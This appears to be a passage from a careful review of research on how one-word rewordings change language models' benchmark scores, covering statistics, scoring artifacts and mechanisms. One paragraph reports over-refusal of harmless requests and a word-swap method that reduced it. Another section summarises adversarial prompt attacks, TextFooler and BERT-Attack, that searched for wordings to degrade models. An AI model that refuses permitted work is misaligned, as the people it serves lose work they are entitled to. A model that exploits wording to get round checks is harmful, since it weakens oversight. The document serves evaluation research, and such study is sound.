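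Using RoBERTa's ten fillers for each word, they generated about fifty neighbours of the first description and ninety or more of the second. They ran each neighbour over the validation items with two 2023 models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. The figures they highlight all come from Llama-2.

| Task description for MMLU-STEM | Accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|
| The following **are multiple** choice questions… (original) | 28.04% |
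| The following **lists** multiple choice questions… | 23.92% |
| The following are **some** choice questions… | 30.86% |

The gap between the second and third rows is 6.94 points, so at least 6.9% of the answers must have differed. The true share could be far higher.

Zhan and colleagues assumed that people would do equally well with all three instructions. They cited research on reading to support this but did not test any people themselves. The assumption is safer for "lists" than for "some choice questions".

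The differences were larger on CoLA. The best neighbour reached 51.2% accuracy and one of the worst only 32.4%, so at least 18.8% of the answers changed. Zhan and colleagues also extracted the model's internal representation of each prompt, a long list of numbers, and used a method called t-SNE to plot all the prompts as points on a flat map. The 51.2% and 32.4% prompts lay very close together. In most cases, the map showed no clear relation between a prompt's position and its accuracy.

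If this is right, nobody can predict how well a wording will work from its similarity to one already tested, even with access to the model's internal states. But the evidence for this is weaker than the accuracy figures. A t-SNE map has to distort distances to fit thousands of dimensions into two, so two points that touch on the map may be further apart in the model.

The accuracies are close to what guessing would achieve. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that picks at random scores about 25%, and all three figures in the table are within six points of that. CoLA has two answers, and even the best neighbour did about as well as random guessing. The experiment shows convincingly that one word can change Llama-2's answers, but it is poor evidence that one word can take away an ability, because the model could barely do either task under any of the reported wordings.

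The reported wordings also stand out among about ninety, and a typical swap may lower performance by much less than the 4.12 points lost with "lists".

### Wordings chosen to do damage

The best-known earlier results come from *PromptRobust*, a 2023 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues that applied attacks such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack to instructions. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they cover older models (Flan-T5-large, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-13B-chat, UL2, ChatGPT and GPT-4). *PromptRobust* excluded three more models because they did badly even with unaltered prompts.

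Zhu and colleagues wrote up to 40 prompts for each of 13 datasets, picked the three best of each type, and attacked those. They measured the damage as a relative loss. If a prompt scores $A(p)$ and its altered version scores $A(p')$, the performance drop rate is

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{A(p')}{A(p)}.$$

Dividing the drop in score by the original score gives 0.25 for a fall from 80% to 60%, and also for a fall from 40% to 30%. This allows comparisons between easy and hard tasks, but readers can easily mistake the result for percentage points.

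| Kind of edit | Average relative loss |
|---|---|
| Typos (two attacks) | 21% and 17% |
| Replaced words (TextFooler, BERT-Attack) | 31% and 33% |
| Irrelevant text at the end (two attacks) | 12% and 11% |
| Prompts written in six other languages, then translated | 22% |

Replacing words reduced performance the most. The paper's introduction gives an average drop of 39% for word replacement, but its results support the lower figures in the table. The drops varied widely. BERT-Attack reduced performance by 52% on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, and by 10% on one translation dataset. For most attacks, the standard deviation was at least as large as the average drop.

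These losses come from an attack program that searched repeatedly for word replacements that lowered performance. It needed about a hundred passes over a dataset to build one damaging prompt. It could change more than one word, and some replacements did not keep the meaning. The figures therefore estimate how much damage a deliberate search for bad wording can do, and are weak evidence about the effect of an ordinary synonym.

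The differences between models were as large as those between attacks. Averaged over all seven attacks, Vicuna lost 69% of its score, Llama-2 51%, ChatGPT 18%, and GPT-4 and UL2 8% each. GPT-4's figure understates its sensitivity because Zhu and colleagues tested it with prompts that had lowered ChatGPT's score. Searching for prompts that worked against GPT-4 itself would have cost too much.

Damaging prompts didn't carry over well from one model to another. Prompts that BERT-Attack had built against ChatGPT lowered T5's scores by only 5% and UL2's by 8%. Vicuna's scores rose on average when it was given prompts built against UL2, though with enormous variation. Poor results with a wording on one model are therefore weak evidence about how it will do on another, so anyone who changes models has to measure again. Scores fell less when prompts included solved examples, by 21% on average with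 three examples compared with about a third with none.

### Many words of the test items

*Same Meaning, Different Scores*, a much larger study from February 2026, changed the test items instead of the instruction. It used a Llama model to rewrite every item in three tests, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by changing only the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The tests were MMLU, with 15,858 questions; 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage; and AMEGA, where models discuss clinical cases and another model scores them out of 50. The 23 models tested ranged from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters and included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

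| Average loss over 23 models | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, points of accuracy | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, points of F1 (overlap with the right phrase) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

This study replaced several words in each question, rather than one word in an instruction. On MMLU it also rewrote the answer options, sometimes losing a technical term that the question was about. Dividing the 7.72 points by the number of changed words therefore would not give the effect of one word, and some of those points come from questions that had become harder for anyone.

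The results give weak evidence that harder questions played a part. On SQuAD, where the rewriting model was told to leave the answer phrase unchanged, synonyms lowered performance only slightly more than changes to sentence structure did. The gap is wide only on MMLU, where the answers changed too. The tests differ in other ways, so this doesn't settle the matter, but testing on a version of MMLU with rewritten questions and the original answer options would.

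The study applied McNemar's test to each model. On MMLU, the loss from synonyms was significant at the 0.001 level for 22 of the 23 models. The exception was the smallest, gemma-3-270m, which scored 13.3% on the original questions, well below chance. Whether a loss is significant depends heavily on the number of questions. Llama-3.2-1B's loss of only 0.9 points on MMLU's nearly 16,000 questions was highly significant, while Qwen3-235B's loss of 2.1 points of exact matches on SQuAD's 1,000 questions was not significant. A significant result shows that a difference probably exists, but the size of the difference has to be judged separately.

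The rankings held up better than the scores. Between the original and synonym versions, $\tau$ was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so if no two models tied, these values correspond to about three, nine and fourteen swapped pairs. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth place to twelfth. But even on AMEGA, about 94% of the pairs kept their order, so the study's conclusion that leaderboards are brittle is better read as a warning against choosing between two models with nearly equal scores. On MMLU, almost every model lost several points and the order barely changed, as one would expect if the rewritten test was simply harder.

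The paper also concludes that larger models are not always more robust. On MMLU, larger models lost more points, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This is partly a floor effect. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7%, about the level of guessing, and could fall almost no further, whereas Qwen3-235B started at 85.5% and lost 9.4 points. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less.

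### Medical synonyms

Alkaeed similarly replaced clinical terms in medical exam questions with other names for the same concept. The five models, all old by now, were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medical text (ClinicalBERT, BioBERT and BioLlama3). The share of valid responses fell by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points, with GPT-3.5 dropping from 99.2% to 96.1%. The share of those valid responses that followed the formatting instructions fell by similar amounts.

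The second measure can catch sensitivity that accuracy and flips in the diagnosis would both miss. In one example, a model had to return its diagnosis as structured data with the labels "answer" and "explanation". After a change of vocabulary, it still gave the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but labelled it "My answer is". A doctor would not mind, but a program that looks for the label "answer" would find nothing.

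The study is hard to compare with the others. It used only 100 questions per condition, and it mainly reports valid responses and similarity scores rather than plain accuracy. It found that "syntactic" changes did more harm than vocabulary changes, the reverse of what *Same Meaning, Different Scores* found. But its syntactic edits could also replace medical terms with related ones, so the two studies mean different things by "syntactic". Some of its replacements were also doubtful synonyms, so a loss of about three points is weak evidence that exact medical synonyms hurt a model's performance.

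### Models released in 2026

The 2024 experiment swapped one word of an instruction for a synonym and measured accuracy. No published study appears to have repeated it on models released in 2026. Recent tests with similar names mostly measure the effects of other changes. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests typos and fillers such as "um". When one word in ten contained a keyboard typo, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, or from 90.5% to 75.8% with its thinking mode on. These losses can't be used to estimate the effect of a synonym, because a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar fragments and a synonym normally doesn't.

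The most careful recent check on rewording, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found no reliable effect. The paper studied models' choices between a person or animal at little risk and an object about to be damaged. In one scene, a dog stands in five centimetres of water, an e-book reader has just fallen in, and the model has to say which it would deal with first.

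To see whether the wording drove the results, the researchers had a Gemini model rewrite each of the 285 prompts once. Two other models judged whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning and constraints, read naturally, and really changed the wording. A rewrite had to satisfy both judges on every point, and 262 did. The researchers read 50 of these and found no change of meaning. Four models then answered each rewritten prompt four times.

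| Model | Chose the person or animal, original | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% | 11.74% | −2.96 (−6.30 to +0.28) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% | 19.47% | +2.10 (−4.82 to +9.06) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% | 15.65% | −1.05 (−5.64 to +3.78) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% | 73.00% | −5.63 (−22.27 to +9.78) |

Each interval in the last column gives the range of changes compatible with the data. All four intervals include zero, as do the four for a second measure, the share of prompts on which a model chose the person or animal at least once in four tries. Li and colleagues report detecting no reliable shift, but add that other rewordings might still have an effect.

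This result is more reassuring for DeepSeek than for Jev, because DeepSeek's interval is narrower. For DeepSeek, a shift of more than about six points is unlikely. For Jev, the data are compatible with a fall of 22 points, which is larger than the gap between the CoLA prompts in the 2024 experiment. The intervals are wide because many prompts are versions of the same scene, with a different breed of dog, for example, and the analysis rightly treats them as 34 groups instead of 262 independent cases. The measure is also a net rate, so it would stay the same if a model switched from the dog to the e-book reader in some scenes and the other way in equally many others.

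*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measures how swapping one word for a synonym changes refusals in 2026 models, including several versions of Qwen3.5 and a Gemma 4 model. The researchers took harmless requests that a model tended to refuse and replaced one word in each with a synonym that sounded less alarming. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. This is good evidence that a single word can still matter to recent models, though the models tested were all fairly small. However, the requests came from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and the researchers used the models' internal states to choose which word to replace. The result therefore doesn't show how much an ordinary synonym would change accuracy on an ordinary instruction.

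## Ruling out false signs of sensitivity

If a model scores 80% under one wording and 74% under another, the changed word may have affected how well it does the task. The same gap can also appear because the scoring rule rejects correct answers, the model's replies vary from run to run, or the test has too few items, and each explanation can be checked separately.

### Correct answers marked wrong

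Exact-match scoring counts an answer as right only if its text equals the expected label, so "B" passes and "The answer is B" fails. Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, and takes the most probable one, without using the model's written reply. A third method gives the question, the correct answer and the reply to a second language model, called a judge model, which labels the reply right or wrong.

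The first two methods can make a change of phrasing look like a loss of ability. For example, if a prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", a model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probabilities of the four option letters at that point poorly predict which option it would name.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The multiple-choice templates differed by far more than one word, since they also changed the requested answer format and sometimes labelled the options with numbers instead of letters.

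The effect can be large, as it was for the open model Gemma-2. Its log-likelihood scores on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, about chance, to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the written replies instead, the average was 90% and the standard deviation only half a point. Gemma-2 had mostly named the right options under all the templates, but the log-likelihood scores did not reflect this. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost the same result.

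Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this by averaging Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of templates. Like Kendall's $\tau$, this correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical. The table compares the four open models on the multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Rank correlation, log-likelihood | Rank correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
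| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The ranking on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was still unstable under the judge, with an average correlation of 0.50. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation only to 0.8, so there must have been larger changes than that.

A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies two expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The rank correlation was 0.96 whether they used the program or the judge.

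They also retested the two models from the one-word experiment. With a judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points for Llama-2 and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral. Some of the gaps in the one-word experiment may therefore come from scoring. But twelve scores with a standard deviation of 1.8 points would typically span about six points from best to worst, so some differences that matter to someone choosing a prompt remained.

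### Single answers that still changed

The same paper gives evidence that real changes remained. Three students marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, using Gemma-2's replies for the multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini's for the others.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
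| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

For about 80 of the 300 questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Exact-match scoring can't explain this, because people marked the answers. Deliberate randomness is also an unlikely cause, since the models always chose the most probable next piece of text.

Hua and colleagues take the table as confirmation that templates have little effect on correctness, which is fair for average accuracy because the answers that become wrong and those that become right largely cancel out. But the claim is too strong for individual answers, especially on GPQA, where nearly half of the questions had mixed results. This figure makes the models look less consistent than a comparison of two prompts would, because a question counts as mixed if even one of its twelve results differs.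 A model guessing at a hard question may also switch answers for almost any reason.

### When a wrongly formatted answer is a real failure

Zhan and colleagues scored replies by exact match, as the large benchmark *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) does for MMLU. They counted any reply other than the expected label as wrong, even if it contained the right answer. They accept that this can push a score below chance, but argue that it better measures whether a model can follow instructions as well as solve the task.

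Zhan and colleagues report that Llama-2 scored 0.03% on MNLI, which has three possible labels, when the prompt included three solved examples. A model that always gave the same label would get about a third of the items right, so Llama-2 must have been writing something other than a bare label almost every time. They also report that models given examples sometimes repeated them or invented new ones.

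Whether such replies are failures depends on who or what reads them. Take an invented test of 1,000 items:

| | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | Incorrect | Exact-match score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 760 | 40 | 200 | 76% | 80% |
| New wording | 480 | 320 | 200 | 48% | 80% |

Someone reading the replies would find the two wordings equally good. But a program that sorts customer emails by matching the label exactly would lose 320 correct answers instead of 40, so the 28-point drop is real for its owner. The missing label "answer" in Alkaeed's medical example is the same kind of failure. The remedy differs from the one for wrong answers, because the owner can make the program accept more formats, or restrict the model's output to the permitted labels, without looking for a better word.

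It is therefore best to report the two scores separately, along with the share of replies in the right format. The one-word experiment reports only exact-match accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the word "lists" made Llama-2 choose worse options or write more replies in the wrong format.

If a scoring rule rejects good answers, collecting more data makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the distortion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink with more items, prompt variants or runs from the effects of fixed choices such as the scoring method.

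### Differences between identical runs

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The simplest way to check for this is to run the original prompt twice. If 12% of answers change between two wordings and 11% change between two runs of the same wording, the new word explains little of the change.

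For accuracy, the check needs the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores from repeated runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so at the usual 5% level the gap has to exceed

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}.$$

*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, ran each model three times under every condition and applied this formula. The standard deviation ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. To meet the formula's threshold, two single runs would have to differ by about half a point for GPT-6 Astra and nearly seven points for Kimi K3. Three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, so *DecoyCount* pools all its models and conditions and uses a single threshold of 1.93 points. Averaging $r$ runs of each wording divides the required gap by $\sqrt{r}$, so ten runs of each would lower Kimi K3's threshold to about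 two points.

Reruns matter most when a question has many acceptable answers. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend products, such as customer-tracking (CRM) software. They started from about 20 requests, wrote around five rewordings of each and ran every prompt 20 times per model setting. For comparison, they ran 50 prompts 30 times each with the wording unchanged.

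They measured how far two lists of recommended brands overlap with the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five brands with three in common have a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43.

| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model | 0.50–0.61 |
| Same prompt, models from different companies | 0.33 |
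| Synonyms and restructured sentences | 0.29 |
| Added region, language or narrower request | 0.14 |

Plain reruns of the same prompt (first row) account for 40 to 50 points of the drop from 1 to 0.29, so rewording doesn't explain all of it. The remaining gap is large. The 95% interval for synonyms and restructured sentences runs from 0.22 to 0.36, well below the figures for plain reruns. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap.

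The study is weaker evidence about a single word. It pools swaps such as "best CRM" to "top CRM" with changes of sentence form and gives no separate figure for synonyms. Some of the restructured requests arguably differ in meaning. "Recommend a CRM" invites one name and "What are the best CRMs?" invites several, and the similarity between a list of one and a list of five can't exceed 0.2. The models also searched the web, so a new word may have brought up different pages that listed different brands, even if the model interpreted both requests the same way. The reruns used a different set of prompts from the rewordings, and all the data come from a single day. Jack and colleagues work for Unusual, a company in the market they studied.

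A cleaner design runs each wording more than once on the same items. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with 25 judge models and 880 items. Each judge answered an item twice under each of two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The effect of rewording is the agreement between answers to the two different instructions minus the agreement between two answers to the same instruction.

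Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 6 points when they decided whether statements were true. The drops of 3 and 5 points on two other tasks were not clearly above the researchers' 2-point threshold for practical importance. A program checked that the paired instructions asked for the same labels, but no independent rater confirmed that they meant the same thing, so part of the drop may reflect real differences in meaning.

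These results also limit what a judge model can show about another model's sensitivity, because the judge is itself sensitive to how its prompt is worded. The judges in *JudgeSense* had no correct answer to compare with, so their task was harder than the judge's task in Hua and colleagues' study. That judge agreed closely with the human markers on most benchmarks, but less closely on NarrativeQA, where answers are free-form phrases about a story. Anyone comparing prompts should keep the judge and its instruction the same.

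Subtracting the rerun figure can mislead when a model is very noisy, as four of the judges show on the coherence task:

| Judge | Same rating, reworded instruction | Same rating, repeated instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 99% | −22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 92% | −18 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84% | 90% | −6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% | 67% | −5 points |

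DeepSeek has the smallest difference, even though its ratings changed most often. Repeating the same instruction already changed its ratings on a third of the items, so rewording had less agreement left to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from a difference when repeating the instruction gives less than 90% agreement. Lowering the temperature may help in such cases, though Jack and colleagues cite findings that commercial services can give different replies even at temperature zero.

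Many studies run each prompt only once. *Brittlebench* did so, and it describes the share of variation it attributes to prompts as an upper limit because that share includes any randomness between runs.

Claims that a word matters because of its meaning need a comparison with a harmless paraphrase as well as with reruns. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested edits to medical cases, such as making the language more uncertain or more colourful. Fourteen effects were larger than the variation between reruns, but twelve of these were indistinguishable from the effect of a harmless paraphrase. Those twelve are still signs of over-sensitivity, but they don't show that the models responded to uncertainty or colour in particular.

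### Too few test items

Accuracy on a sample of items is an estimate of accuracy on all items of that kind. If a model gets a share $A$ of $n$ items right, the standard error of the estimate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}},$$

and the true figure lies within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard error is $\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$. Two wordings tested on the same items usually succeed on many of the same ones, so this formula tends to overstate the error. McNemar's test avoids this problem, but Zhan and colleagues don't give the counts it needs.

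Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the CoLA result. The two wordings scored 32.4% and 51.2% on 1,043 sentences, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.5 points. The gap of 18.8 points is almost nine times its standard error of 2.1 points. McNemar's test would give the lowest statistic if the model got every sentence it answered correctly under one wording wrong under the other. Even then, the statistic would be 44, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

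Sources disagree about which subjects belong to MMLU-STEM, so the number of items has to be inferred. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, counts anatomy as a STEM subject, but *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) lists 18 subjects without it. Those 18 subjects have 321 validation questions according to *hendrycks_test*, TensorFlow's catalogue page for the dataset, and anatomy would bring the total to 335. The original instruction's score of 28.04% matches 90 out of 321, and no whole number out of 335 gives that percentage, so 321 is almost certainly the right number of items.

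The change to "some choice questions" raised the score by 2.8 points, or about nine questions. Each score has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3.6. The gain is smaller than the standard error of the difference, so by this calculation chance could easily have produced it.

The gain could still be significant under McNemar's test if very few answers had changed. An exact calculation shows that the new wording would have to make no more than four correct answers wrong while correcting thirteen wrong ones. So few changes seem unlikely for a model that was close to guessing.

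The gap between the best and worst reported MMLU-STEM wordings is 6.9 points, about twice its standard error of 3.5. This would be borderline evidence of sensitivity if the two wordings had been chosen in advance, but it is weaker here because they were singled out by their scores from at least ninety.

Llama-2 did get about nine more of these 321 questions right with "some choice questions", but with so few questions it is uncertain whether that wording would also do better on new ones, which is what someone choosing a prompt needs to know. Running the same questions again wouldn't settle this, since repeated runs reduce only the randomness in the model's replies. New questions would help, and MMLU has 3,018 test questions in the same 18 subjects. On those, a gain of 2.8 points would be 2.4 standard errors.

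The next table shows how far apart two wordings' scores must be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level when both scores are near 50%. The middle column assumes their results are unrelated. The last column assumes only one item in ten changes between right and wrong, in which case the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{b+c}\,/\,n$.

| Test items | Gap needed, unrelated results | Gap needed, 10% of items change |
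|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 321 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,043 | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 3,018 | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |

Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many items. Recording every answer takes much less work, because the researcher can then count how many answers changed between wordings and use the smaller detectable gap when few did.

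## Why one word can change an answer, and which wordings hold steady

Fair scoring, repeated runs and a large test remove the false signs of sensitivity, but some rewordings still change a model's answers. Three papers from 2026 offer explanations. All three rely on a model's internal states or exact output probabilities, which most users of commercial models can't see, so they are more useful for judging general advice about wording than for testing a particular prompt.

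### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, began by asking Llama-3.1-8B for the antonyms of the same words in several ways, and accuracy differed between prompts by a factor of four. Some prompts were instructions, such as "Give me the antonym of the following word". Others only listed examples, such as "narrow: wide; avoid: confront", and left the model to infer the task. The whole prompt changed, so the factor of four doesn't measure the effect of replacing one word with a synonym.

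The researchers looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the place where the model is about to write. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. Each head outputs a list of numbers, which a technique called the logit lens translates into words. For the prompt "The antonym of push is", the outputs of some heads translated to "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the task rather than the answer, "pull".

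Yang and colleagues call these components lexical task heads. A head counts as one for a given style of prompt if, in at least 10% of the prompts, one of its top ten words appears on a list of terms for the task. Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, point to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo" when the prompt asks for the capital of Japan. On average, instructions and lists of examples shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads.

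To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers gave the model a prompt with no task in it, such as "Japan:". They then replaced the heads' outputs with the average outputs from prompts that did ask for capitals, and the model often answered with the capital. Across 17 simple tasks, such replacements accounted for 10% to 90% of performance. Outputs recorded while the model named currencies didn't have the same effect on capitals.

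Prompts that led to wrong answers tended to activate fewer of these heads, and more weakly. In one example, the model had to name the producer of the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, and gave the film's title instead of "Dodge". On this account, the signal for "company" was too weak to overcome the association between the car and the film. When the researchers inserted strengthened outputs from successful prompts into failed ones, this corrected some of the wrong answers, and more retrieval heads pointed to the right answer.

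This shows that strengthening the signal can make a failed prompt work. It is weaker evidence that a weak signal caused the failure, because a strong enough signal can override almost anything. In another test, strengthening the heads for "Python" made the model write Python 90% of the time, although the prompt specified JavaScript.

Some wrong answers came from a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model gave "America" for the Bluesmobile, since North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. In a number-list task, the examples "[2, 5] → 2" and "[4, 3] → 4" fit both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number". Accuracy on the even-number rule was 0%, compared with 94% when the examples ruled out the first-number rule. But a person could reasonably have picked the first number too. If a new word gives an instruction a second reasonable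 reading, a changed answer isn't over-sensitivity.

The study doesn't explain the effect of swapping one synonym for another. The two most similar instructions in its list are "Translate the following English sentences to Spanish" and the same text with "word" in place of "sentences", which aren't synonyms. The study also doesn't explain why one phrasing activates the heads more than another, so a writer can't use it to predict whether "antonym" or "opposite" will work better. On some tasks the heads account for only a tenth of performance, and a largely separate set of heads represents tasks in a form that doesn't translate into words.

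In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy as the researchers added solved examples to the prompt.

### A ceiling on how far the output can move

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) treat the model as a mathematical function and ask how much its output can change when the wording changes slightly. At each layer, the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two wordings, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the model's next piece of text is $y$, such as the letter of the correct option.

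A Taylor expansion approximates a complicated function near a known point. Its first-order version uses a straight line:

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx g \cdot \Delta h.$$

Here $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$ is the shift in the hidden state. The gradient $g$ lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in $h_0$ changes. The product of two such lists can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

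$$|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)| \lesssim \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

The right-hand side is an approximate upper bound on the change. The linear approximation leaves out the function's curvature, so its error grows with the size of the shift.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands, and the gradient is (0.08, −0.06), which has length 0.1. One synonym shifts the hidden state by (3, 4) and another by (−4, 3). Both shifts have length 5, so the ceiling for both words is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

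| | Shift | Ceiling | Predicted change in log probability | Probability of the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym 1 | (3, 4) | 0.5 | 0.08 × 3 − 0.06 × 4 = 0 | stays at 70% |
| Synonym 2 | (−4, 3) | 0.5 | 0.08 × (−4) − 0.06 × 3 = −0.5 | falls from 70% to 42% |

A change of −0.5 in the log probability multiplies the probability by about 0.61, so with synonym 2 a wrong option could become the most probable. Whether the answer changes depends on the direction of the shift, but the ceiling depends only on its length, so the change can be small even when the ceiling is high.

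Liu and Chu measured both parts of the ceiling, the gradient and the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts, in 11 models, using twelve templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank towards the later layers, but the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the ceiling rose. They contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier that moved pictures of the same class closer together through the first three of its four stages. They conclude that language models scatter equivalent prompts instead of clustering them, which leaves room for different answers.

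The comparison with ResNet is uneven. Liu and Chu scaled ResNet's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only between unscaled vectors, and distances between those can grow simply because the vectors get longer from layer to layer, even if they point in increasingly similar directions.

They also copied the hidden state of one wording into the model's run on another. For Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap between the two wordings in the correct answer's log probability was 2.49 without copying. It fell to 1.66 when they copied a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through, and 0.73 at three quarters. A gap of 2.49 means the correct answer is about twelve times as probable with one wording as with the other, while 0.73 means about twice. The gap shrank in every model tested. But copying makes the rest of the run partly a run on the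 other prompt, so the outputs were likely to converge whatever caused the original difference.

Some of the gap may also come from the fault that Hua and colleagues found in log-likelihood scoring. Several of the templates end in "Answer:", after which a letter naturally comes next, while others stop after the last option, where a model might begin a sentence. The same problem affects another of Liu and Chu's results, that in nine of the 11 models the template explained more of the variation in the output score than the question did.

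Liu and Chu tested one-word swaps by replacing "helpful" with "useful", "smart" or "friendly" in "You are a very helpful AI assistant" and, later in the template, changing "correct answer" to "suitable answer". Early swaps shifted the hidden state more than late ones in Qwen1.5-4B, but less in the smaller Qwen models. The older GPT-2 and Pythia families showed no such trend with size. In most comparisons, typos caused the largest shifts, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether swapping a word shifts the hidden state more than adding or moving words.

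Liu and Chu also report that, within each model family, models with a higher average ceiling scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But each family had only two or three models, and any two points fit a straight line perfectly. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the analysis covers only the next piece of text, so the findings may not hold for long answers or current large models.

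### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split a model's output into contributions from combinations of words. Their output score is $v = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. They hide words behind a placeholder and record how the score changes. If $v(T)$ is the score when only the words in $T$ are visible, the interaction of a set of words $S$ is

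$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

Qin and colleagues give the example "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose the score for that meaning is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible, and 1.5 with both visible. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2, the part of the score that appears only when both words are visible. They also compute a second kind of interaction, which takes effect when at least one word of a set is visible.

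The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the model's scores closely. This is more informative than the fact that all the interactions add up exactly to the score. That is true of any function, so it isn't evidence that the model uses these combinations.

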